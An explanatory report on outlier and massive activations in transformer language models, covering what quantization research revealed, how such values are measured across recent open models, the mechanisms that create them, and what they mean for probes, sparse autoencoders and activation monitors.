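# Outlier activations in transformers: what quantization research implies for interpretability and monitoring

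## What are outlier activations, and why did quantization research find them?

Outlier activations are values inside a transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) that are far larger than the values around them. They sit in a few fixed coordinates of the model's internal vectors. Some appear on almost every token of a text, while others appear only at particular positions, such as the first, and can be a thousand times the typical value. Researchers learned much of what they know about outliers from work on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and make the model run faster. This requires rounding the numbers, and outliers make the rounding less accurate. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they are still the main obstacle to training and running models at low precision.

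People who study what goes on inside models work with the same vectors, so they inherit the same outliers.

### The vectors and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, which has 4,096 numbers in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Each entry in the vector is a coordinate, also called a dimension or channel. The values of the coordinates are activations. They depend on the input, whereas weights are learned in training and stay the same for every input.

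Each layer has two parts. In the first, attention, "heads" carry information from one token to another. A head computes a score for every token it can draw on. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to output a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's whole effect as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

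Most recent models apply RMSNorm before each part. It divides the vector by its root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared coordinate), then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. Dividing every coordinate by the same number preserves their ratios, so normalization alone does not remove an outlier.

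This report discusses three tools for reading activations. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of an activation vector's coordinates with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. An activation monitor is a probe or similar detector that runs on a deployed model and flags, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses such probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe on the activations of its Claude model screens all traffic. Probes are appealing because they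 need little extra computation, since they reuse activations that the model computes anyway (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026).

### What one large value does to rounding

The simplest common form of quantization is symmetric round-to-nearest. To store a vector x with b bits, one first computes a step size from its largest absolute value:

s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Quantization then divides every value by s and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. These whole numbers range from −7 to 7 with 4 bits and from −127 to 127 with 8 bits. The computer stores them along with s, and multiplying them by s gives an approximation of x. Each recovered value is within s/2 of the original, so a larger s allows larger rounding errors.

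Take the vector (0.4, −0.3, 0.9, 60), with one outlier. This is what comes back after rounding:

| Setting | Step size | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 8 bits | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.94 | 60 |
| 4 bits, without the 60 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.26 | 0.90 | – |

At 4 bits, the three ordinary values round to zero. At 8 bits, they are preserved only roughly, and 0.4 and −0.3 come back with the same magnitude. Without the outlier, 4-bit quantization is more accurate than 8-bit quantization with it. The outlier of 60 makes the quantization step about 67 times wider, so the other values lose about six bits of precision.

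One could instead cap the range at, say, 1, so that the 60 becomes 1. This reduces rounding error but introduces clipping error, which matters because the model's output depends heavily on the large value.

The same arithmetic applies to weights and activations, but weights are much easier to round. They are fixed, so an engineer can inspect them and tune the grid in advance. Activations depend on the input, so the step size has to come from sample data or be calculated during each run. Rounding only the weights saves memory, but using the fast integer arithmetic of modern chips requires rounding both.

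Rounding error also depends on how many values share a step size. The activations for a text form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. With one scale per tensor, the largest value in the table sets the step size for every entry. One scale per token limits the loss of precision to rows that contain an outlier, which helps if few rows do. If the same coordinate is large on nearly every token, nearly every row contains an outlier and per-token scales help little. One scale per channel (column) would stop that coordinate from affecting the step size for the others.

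Giving each coordinate its own scale is inefficient. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) explains why. Multiplying activations by a weight matrix means summing over coordinates. If all coordinates of a token share one scale, the hardware can add up whole numbers and multiply by the scale once at the end. If each coordinate has its own scale, the hardware has to rescale repeatedly as it adds. The efficient scales therefore group a token's outlier coordinates with its ordinary ones, when this kind of outlier calls for scaling them separately.

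### How the outliers came to light

Researchers had seen the outliers before anyone linked them to rounding errors. The early work studied BERT and related models. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and it reads a whole passage at once instead of generating text. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, collected 3.68 million token vectors from the layers of BERT's base version. In 96.6% of them, the smallest value was in the same coordinate, number 557 out of 768. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, one coordinate had the largest value in every vector.

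Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found a few outlier coordinates at the same position through many layers of BERT and several other models, and showed that disabling them severely damages the models. The position of these coordinates seems to depend on chance during training, since two published copies of the same BERT configuration have outliers at different coordinates.

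Unlike those two groups, Bondarenko and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm were working on compression. They rounded BERT to 8 bits and tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The full-precision model averaged 83.06. Rounding only the weights didn't lower the average (83.23), but rounding only the activations lowered it to 70.25.

Researchers looked for the source of the accuracy loss by rounding all activations except one kind, and repeating this for each kind. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, rounding every activation gave a score of 42.67. Leaving only the residual stream just after the feed-forward layer unrounded raised the score to 82.56, close to the 84.91 at full precision. A few coordinates of those vectors took extreme values across many inputs. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reproduces the failure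 and reports that setting the rounding range by a percentile, which clips the largest values, does not recover the accuracy. This suggests that the large values carry signal rather than noise.

BERT is small by later standards. The problem took on another size when Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, set out to run text-generating models with up to 175 billion parameters in 8-bit arithmetic. They measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), on one family of models before and after rounding:

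| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit original | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per tensor | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token and per weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier coordinates in 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

After ordinary 8-bit rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than the model half its size. Leaving about 0.1% of the coordinates in 16 bits undoes this decline (last row), which shows that it came from rounding those coordinates.

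Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude was at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because treating values of that magnitude or higher separately was enough to stop quantization from worsening perplexity, and they chose the two percentages so that their smallest model had a single outlier. The cutoff of 6 is therefore a practical choice, and it means little in a model whose activations have a different overall scale.

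By this definition, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values in the 6.7-billion-parameter model, all in just 6 coordinates. Values in the other coordinates usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, and the outliers were 3 to 20 times larger than the largest of these. Most outlier coordinates kept one sign throughout. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by 0.1 percent.

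In a blog post about the paper, Dettmers gives a sample row with nine ordinary values, such as −0.10, 0.34 and −2.11, and one outlier, −67. Even when the row has its own scale, converting it to 8 bits and back turns eight of the nine ordinary values into 0 or ±0.53. This is the column problem described above. The outliers recur on most tokens, so giving each token its own scale hardly helps.

### Do outliers emerge with scale?

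The paper also gives an influential account of how outliers arise as models grow, though it describes the models of 2022 and later work has revised it. When the models were sorted by number of parameters, outliers seemed to spread abruptly. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. 8-bit rounding began to fail at about the same size. But when Dettmers and colleagues sorted the same models by perplexity, the spread followed a smooth curve. They concluded that size is only one of several causes.

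The jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models differ in more than size. The 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model belongs to a family that Meta trained with its fairseq software. Within the fairseq family, the share of affected positions does not rise steadily with size. It is 22%, 47%, 18%, 75% and 73%, in order from the 125-million-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one. The most common outlier in the smallest fairseq model has a median of −23, against −7 in a GPT-2 model of nearly the same size. Plain 8-bit rounding also badly degraded that fairseq model, as the table above shows. Something about the training, and not only the parameter count, must be responsible for these differences.

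Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* by training the same 6-billion-parameter architecture from scratch several times and varying only the training settings. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the model lost 0.09% of its performance at 8 bits, compared with 1.36% when the penalty was a hundred times weaker. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, also helped. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, hurt, and so did training in the 16-bit format fp16 instead of bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes.

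The 1.36% loss is modest, so the weight-decay comparison shows the direction of that setting's effect but doesn't reproduce the collapse in the table. Stronger evidence comes from a 52-billion-parameter model trained with the best settings. Although the model was far larger than the supposed threshold, simple 8-bit rounding reduced its performance by about a quarter of a percent.

Other results also suggest that model size is neither necessary nor sufficient for severe outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a modified transformer layer that, at 1.2 billion parameters, kept a statistical measure of outlier severity at least ten times lower throughout training. In vision models, *S2D* (2026) finds that outliers grow from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, which have identical architectures but progressively longer training. Their training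 objectives also differ, so training length may not be the whole explanation. Outliers still occur in recent models. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) traces them through models trained in a 4-bit format and recommends higher precision for the operations they disturb most.

### Why an interpreter should care

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, and Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to deploy monitoring that inspects activations. The tools for this are trained on the same activation vectors that cause large rounding errors in quantization because a few of their values are much larger than the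 rest.

Sparse autoencoders usually train on squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Squaring gives large values much more weight. In the vector (0.4, −0.3, 0.9, 60), the squares add up to about 3,601, and the outlier, 60, contributes 3,600. An autoencoder that returned the 60 and put zero everywhere else would miss only 0.03% of the total. Its error would be smaller than that of an autoencoder that got the three small values exactly right but missed the 60 by 2%.

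If the 60 were the same on every token, the autoencoder could store it once as a constant, and the loss would then depend on the rest. Outliers cause trouble when they vary from token to token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers' activations, while in models without such values it took hundreds.

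Outliers affect probes somewhat differently. The probes of Kramár and colleagues, for example, are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong classifications rather than errors in reproducing the activation, so the loss does not include the outlier's square. But a linear probe's score is still a weighted sum of coordinates, so a weight of 0.01 on the coordinate with value 60 moves the score as far as a weight of 1.5 on the coordinate with value 0.4.

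## Which kinds of outlier exist, and how large are they today?

In papers, "outlier" can mean at least four things: single extreme values on a few tokens, coordinates that are large on many tokens, coordinates that keep nearly the same large value on every token, and unusually large weights. A rule that detects one of these can miss another in the same model.

### Four kinds of outlier

A massive activation is a single extreme value at one coordinate of one token. The term comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to Meta's LLaMA2-7B and looked at the roughly 40,000 values in a middle layer. At most four were massive, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2.

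An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large on many tokens, though usually far less extreme than a massive activation. Dettmers and colleagues studied this kind, and Sun and colleagues used their definition to find 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these dimensions held massive activations. The two kinds may overlap in other models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows coordinates in GPT2-Medium that are large at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token.

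A constant-offset dimension has a large mean and varies little. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a handful of these in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3. They use a ratio, γ, to compare the size of the offset with the variation. A constant-offset dimension is large on most tokens, so it can count as an outlier dimension, but many outlier dimensions vary too much to be constant offsets.

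Massive activations are sometimes called constant too, but in the sense that their value on the token where they occur changes little from text to text. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. They are not constant across tokens. A coordinate that is 2,500 on one token out of 4,096 and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 39 across tokens, whereas a constant offset would have a standard deviation of zero.

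Outlier weights are learned parameters, so probes and autoencoders do not read them directly. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) catalogues both outlier weights and outlier activations in LLaMA2-7B.

The names for different kinds of outlier overlap badly. Most of the names below come from a comparison in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

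| Kind | Where the large values are | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | A few coordinates of a few tokens | Massive spike, activation spike, massive outlier, token-wise outlier, residual-state peak |
| Outlier dimension | The same coordinate on many tokens | Outlier feature, channel-wise outlier, normal outlier |
| Constant-offset dimension | The same coordinate, with nearly the same value on every token | Dimension-level outlier, sometimes channel-wise outlier |
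| Outlier weight | Learned parameters | Weight outlier |

Some papers don't follow these distinctions. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* uses the word "outlier" for both massive activations and outlier dimensions. Simon and colleagues describe the outliers reported by Sun's group and Dettmers's group as token-level, although the ones Dettmers's group reported recur in the same coordinates on most tokens.

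An "attention outlier", also called an attention sink, is a token on which many heads put most of their weight. The term describes attention weights, not activations. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes a rule that classes a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by some factor, such as 1,000. The weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average total is 1 and no total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can qualify.

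### What each measurement detects

Dettmers and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier only if it is large at 6% or more of token positions. In a text of 4,096 tokens, that is about 246 tokens, so a value that is extreme on only one or two tokens never counts, however large it is. The fixed cutoff of 6 is also a problem, because Ahmadian and colleagues found no outlier dimensions by this definition in their 6-billion-parameter models, even though some of those models lost more accuracy than others under rounding. When they lowered the cutoff to 4.2, their smallest model had exactly one outlier dimension, and most variants still had none. They then tried setting a separate cutoff for each token, equal to the token's mean plus four standard deviations.

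Sun and colleagues loosely define a massive activation as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens and coordinates in that layer's hidden state. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two thresholds but takes the median over only the token that contains the activation. The two definitions can disagree because a token with a massive activation may also have unusual values in its other coordinates. Both definitions exclude a coordinate that is 60 on every token, because its magnitude is below 100.

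*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) defines a channel-wise outlier as a coordinate whose mean is more than four standard deviations above the average of the whole table of activations and whose own standard deviation is below 1/3. Because the rule requires low variation, it selects constant offsets. Like the 6 above, the 1/3 depends on the model's overall scale. In every model tested, these outliers first appeared after the first normalization, and its learned gains, rather than its division, added to their number. Measuring the residual stream can therefore miss outliers that are present in the normalized vector.

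Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of values are:

kurtosis = mean of (x − mean)⁴ / variance²

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and close to n when one value out of n dominates. The result depends on which values are included. For example, a coordinate that is normally distributed around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1 has a kurtosis of 3 across tokens, the same as an ordinary coordinate, because the formula subtracts the mean. Across the coordinates of a single token, the same offset would stand out.

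The crest factor is the largest absolute value in a vector divided by the vector's root-mean-square. It matters for rounding because it determines how wide the quantization step is relative to the root-mean-square. With d coordinates it can't exceed √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096. A vector of 4,096 normally distributed values has a crest factor of about 4. If one coordinate is 2,000 and the others are 0.2, the crest factor is already almost exactly 64, and raising the 2,000 to 20,000 barely changes it. RMSNorm divides by the same root-mean-square, so the crest factor is also the largest absolute value a later layer receives, before the learned gains are applied.

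The last and simplest measurement is M, the largest absolute value anywhere in the model. It matters most for number formats with a fixed range, such as the 16-bit format fp16, which ends at about 65,500. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma 3 models exceed this limit and turn into infinities. M alone is less informative for ordinary quantization, because multiplying every activation by ten also multiplies M and the step size by ten, so the rounded whole numbers stay the same.

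### Sizes in recent open models

Chen, Tian and colleagues measured M in 27 checkpoints (released sets of weights). The main analysis covers 24 of them, from eight families, and the other three are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model. They ran the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material) through every model and recorded activations at six kinds of location, including the residual stream. To check that M didn't depend on a few unusual texts, they repeated the measurement on random subsets for four models. Results varied by about 10% at most, far less than the differences between models.

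The table is a selection, with values from one representative location per model. The ratio is the largest value divided by the median magnitude of the same token.

| Checkpoint | Largest value | Token's median | Ratio | Meets the criterion, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.2 | 55 | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 184 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | 280 | No |
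| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Gemma2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,200 | Yes |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 | Yes |

The largest values range from about a hundred in Qwen3.5 to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it. Within most families, M grows with parameter count, but it varies much more between families. M rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, so newer models do not consistently have smaller or larger outliers.

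By the survey's count, 20 of the 24 main checkpoints meet the Sun criterion, which requires a ratio of 1,000. Two of those 20 are doubtful, because the ratio is 59 for Gemma2-2B and about 740 for Qwen3.5-27B at the locations the survey lists.

A model can fail the criterion because its peak activation is too small or because the ratio of that peak to the ordinary values on the same token is too low. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a huge peak, but its ordinary values are also large, so the ratio stays below 1,000. The three failing Qwen3.5 models have small peaks, and the survey attributes their failures to a low overall scale. However, the peaks of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (956 and 132) are both above 100, so these two models formally fail on the ratio, like Qwen2.5-1.5B. The peak of Qwen3.5-0.8B is in the output of the final normalization, outside the layers to which the criterion applies. Failing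 the criterion is a poor guide to how easy a model is to quantize, since the failing models include peaks of both 122 and 7,968.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks. M is 23.4 times lower in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B than in the dense (ordinary) Qwen3-32B, and 14.0 times lower in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B than in the dense Qwen3.5-27B. These are only two pairs, and their training may differ in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, but its peak is above 40,000. Most of the gap in the Qwen3 pair is a difference in overall scale, since the token's median is also about 21 times lower in the mixture-of-experts model and the ratio of M to the median is nearly equal in the two models (2,600 and 2,800).

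Instruction tuning had a much smaller effect. M did not change in Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose by 0.5% in the 7B model and fell by a factor of 1.4 in the 32B model, mainly because of late layers. For middle layers, a measurement on a base model is probably a fair guide to its instruction-tuned version.

The survey also describes two patterns, judged by eye, in how the largest value changes with depth. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, it jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows more gradually and often peaks late. In 22 of the 24 checkpoints, the overall maximum is in the residual stream, which most probes and autoencoders take as input.

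To connect M with rounding error, Chen, Tian and colleagues rounded the activations in the peak layer of eight models to 8 bits, using one scale per tensor. They compared the activations' energy (sum of squares) with the error's. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the ratio was 29 decibels, so the error had about 0.1% of the activations' energy. Most models with medium or high peaks reached only 10 to 14 decibels, an error of 4 to 10%. The relation is loose, though, because Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also have low peaks but had much larger errors than Qwen3.5-0.8B.

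When the rounding range instead covered only 99.9% of the values and clipped the rest, the signal-to-noise ratio of most medium- and high-peak models fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels. The error then had more than 90% as much energy as the signal, so nearly all the signal's energy must have been in the top 0.1% of values. The 4 to 10% error under ordinary rounding is therefore more worrying than it sounds, because the other 99.9% of values had less than a tenth of the energy between them, and erasing most of them would produce an error of that size.

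### Which tokens and layers hold them

Whether a Gemma model has massive activations, and how large they are, can depend on the beginning-of-sequence token that many tokenizers put in front of each text. Owen and colleagues ran the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold" with and without this token. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with it. Three Gemma 3 models had them either way, but they were much smaller without it. All the Gemma models also predicted text worse without the token. Sun and colleagues left it out by default.

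Models also differ in which other tokens have massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has them, whereas in Mixtral-8x7B words such as "and" and "of" have them too. Owen and colleagues found them on ordinary content words, such as "polished" and "cold", in Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models. They found none in OLMo-2-7B.

Hybrid models alternate ordinary attention layers with linear attention layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the token with the largest activation changes from layer to layer more often in hybrids. That token is therefore a less reliable guide to the attention sink, so they picked the token that receives the most attention and tracked its largest activation through the layers.

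In ten small hybrids with one ordinary attention layer in every twelve, this value peaked just before an ordinary attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, compared with 9.1% for a randomly chosen layer. It dropped between peaks, but less so when the ordinary layers were closer together. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, the value between peaks averaged 18% of the lower neighbouring peak with one ordinary layer in twelve, and 78% with one in three. As ordinary attention becomes more frequent, the separate spikes merge into the long plateau seen in LLaMA2.

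Twelve public hybrid models, with up to 397 billion parameters, show a similar but less regular pattern. The peak was in the expected layer 75% of the time in Nemotron-H-8B and 100% of the time in several others. Some of these values are below the cutoff of 100 for massive activations. In the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the sink token's largest value between peaks averages about 20, roughly ten times that of other tokens.

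### What to measure first

A method tuned on one model family may not fit another. Dropping the first token removes every massive activation in LLaMA2-13B, but leaves those on the full stop in LLaMA2-7B and on "and" in Mixtral. A cutoff of 100 would miss the plateau in that Qwen3.5 model. The choice of layer does not transfer either, because neighbouring layers of a hybrid model can differ several-fold.

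The sensible first measurement is the largest absolute value at each token position, along with its coordinate and the token's median. It should be taken at the exact layer and location that the probe or autoencoder will read, on text formatted as in deployment, including any beginning-of-sequence token. A few positions with values far above the rest indicate massive activations. If the same coordinate is largest on most tokens, it is probably an outlier dimension, and its mean and standard deviation across tokens show whether it is a constant offset. M for the whole model, which a survey is most likely to report, cannot distinguish these cases.

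## How do transformers produce outliers, and what do they use them for?

Researchers can now trace a massive activation from the weights that create it to the attention heads that use it. They know much less about the mechanism behind outlier dimensions, which are large on many tokens, but have more evidence about what information those dimensions carry. This section therefore starts with massive activations.

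### One early layer writes the spike

In most models, one or two early blocks write a massive activation into the residual stream, which carries it through the middle of the network until a late block removes it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these steps in Llama and Qwen models. The paper counts the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate blocks, so LLaMA2-7B has 64. In that model, the massive activation appears in the output of block 4, the feed-forward part of the second layer, and disappears at block 62.

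The feed-forward part of these models computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

Here h is the token's normalized vector, the three W's are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. For the tokens that spike, SiLU barely changes its input, so the block in effect multiplies two linear functions of h, which makes each output coordinate a quadratic function of h.

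Any such function is a sum of squared projections of h onto perpendicular directions, each with its own multiplier. In ordinary coordinates no multiplier stands out. In the coordinates that hold massive activations, a single multiplier λ dwarfs the rest:

output at coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where s is a direction of length 1. Normalization (leaving aside the learned gains) gives h a length of √d, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 coordinates, so only the direction of h matters. If h points in a random direction, its projection onto s is about 1 and the output is about λ. If h points exactly along s, the projection is 64 and the output is 4,096 λ.

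The spiking coordinates of a model all have nearly the same s, so a token that lines up with s activates them all together, in proportions fixed by their λ's. In measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues, the two massive activations on LLaMA2-7B's first token average 2,557 and −1,507, and each has a standard deviation of 5.5% of its mean's magnitude, as one would expect if they grow and shrink together.

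The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and that map turns its vector towards s. The token's identity hardly matters. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position, at least 98% of them spiked in each of seven models, though the same items rarely did so in later positions. Most exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed from their random starting values. Full stops and line breaks line up with s for a similar reason. In the early layers, many heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so attention affects them much as it does a first token.

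After that, the spike persists because the values the middle layers add to the spiking coordinates are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same abrupt onset in Qwen3-4B. They attribute it partly to the normalization just before the feed-forward block. Its learned gains are large in the coordinates where the first token already has most of its magnitude, so that token is enlarged before it enters the block.

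The quadratic formula explains why the jump is so sudden, but spikes can form without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward designs. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard design, 688 when a single linear layer replaced it, and 637 in a model made only of attention layers. In the last two models, the value had to build up over several layers.

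### Sometimes a single weight is responsible

In the formula above, λ is large partly because W_down contains a few unusually large entries. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, had already found some of these entries and tested what happens without them. In Llama-7B, setting one weight to zero cut the massive activation by 75% and wrecked the model:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
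|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| Without the one weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2 | 6.1 |
| Without the one weight, massive activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

One run of the model on one prompt is enough to find such a weight. In the layer that contains it, both the input and the output of W_down have an extreme value. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and the position of the extreme output gives its row. In LLaMA2-7B, the weight is in the second layer and writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two that hold massive activations. Most models Yu and colleagues examined have at most three such weights, and instruction tuning did not change their positions.

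The last row of the table shows the result of removing the weight but restoring the activation it creates. This recovered a reported 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect other tokens. The true share may be lower, because two of the seven restored scores equal the original model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%.

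Not every model depends on a weight like this. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but reports that zeroing the largest weights in some other modern models does nothing, so size alone is a poor way to find the weights a model depends on.

### Normalization turns the spike into a constant

Attention receives each token's vector only after RMSNorm, which removes nearly all the differences between tokens that have a huge coordinate.

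Take the first token of LLaMA2-7B, with 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates and values of around 0.2 in the other 4,094. The root-mean-square of the whole vector is about 46. Dividing by it gives:

| | Spike 1 | Spike 2 | A typical other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RMSNorm | 2,557 | −1,507 | 0.2 |
| After RMSNorm | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.004 |

If both spikes were 10% larger, the root-mean-square would be 10% larger too, and the result would still be 55.1 and −32.5. If the other 4,094 coordinates all changed sign, each would move by less than 0.01. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the spikes, which the shared direction s keeps nearly fixed.

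Chen, Lee and colleagues found that the normalized coordinates of LLaMA2-7B's sink token are nearly constant across texts, with a variance of about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. They add that a model can have several such vectors, with each sink token close to one of them.

An attention head scores a token by comparing that token's key with a query computed from the attending token. A constant vector gives a constant key, so during training a head can learn to produce queries that point towards that key regardless of the text. Chen, Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.5 between ordinary queries and the sink's key, and about −0.2 between ordinary queries and ordinary keys. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, such a gap can give the sink most of the attention weight.

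The head then takes a value vector from the sink. The weights that compute this vector map the constant vector almost to zero. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the sink therefore adds very little to the residual stream, because only the remaining 5% is spread across the other tokens.

### How the spike develops in training

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* follows these coordinates through training, using small models trained for the purpose and saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. Which coordinates win is a matter of chance. Three copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed have no coordinate in common among their top three. (That the spikes sit in single coordinates at all is usually put down to the Adam optimizer, which scales its updates separately for each parameter.)

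The coordinates that end up largest are determined early in training. In one Pythia-410M run, the final top three were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. The other large coordinates then faded, and the top three's share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

These coordinates are partly redundant. At step 16,000, zeroing any one of the three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08. The group can therefore matter even if zeroing only its largest coordinate has little effect.

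Weight decay strongly affects the size of massive activations. In the paper's experiments, the peak value was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. Similarly, in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that strong weight decay makes models easier to quantize. How decay reduces the peak is less clear. With ordinary decay, the weights that write the massive activation kept growing while the activation itself was already shrinking, and the paper leaves the cause open. Its controlled experiments also used a model with only 51 million parameters.

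### Five accounts of what they are for

An attention head's weights must sum to one, even when no token has useful information for it. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort argued in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) that heads handle this by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so they output almost nothing. The massive activation makes that token easy for heads to attend to.

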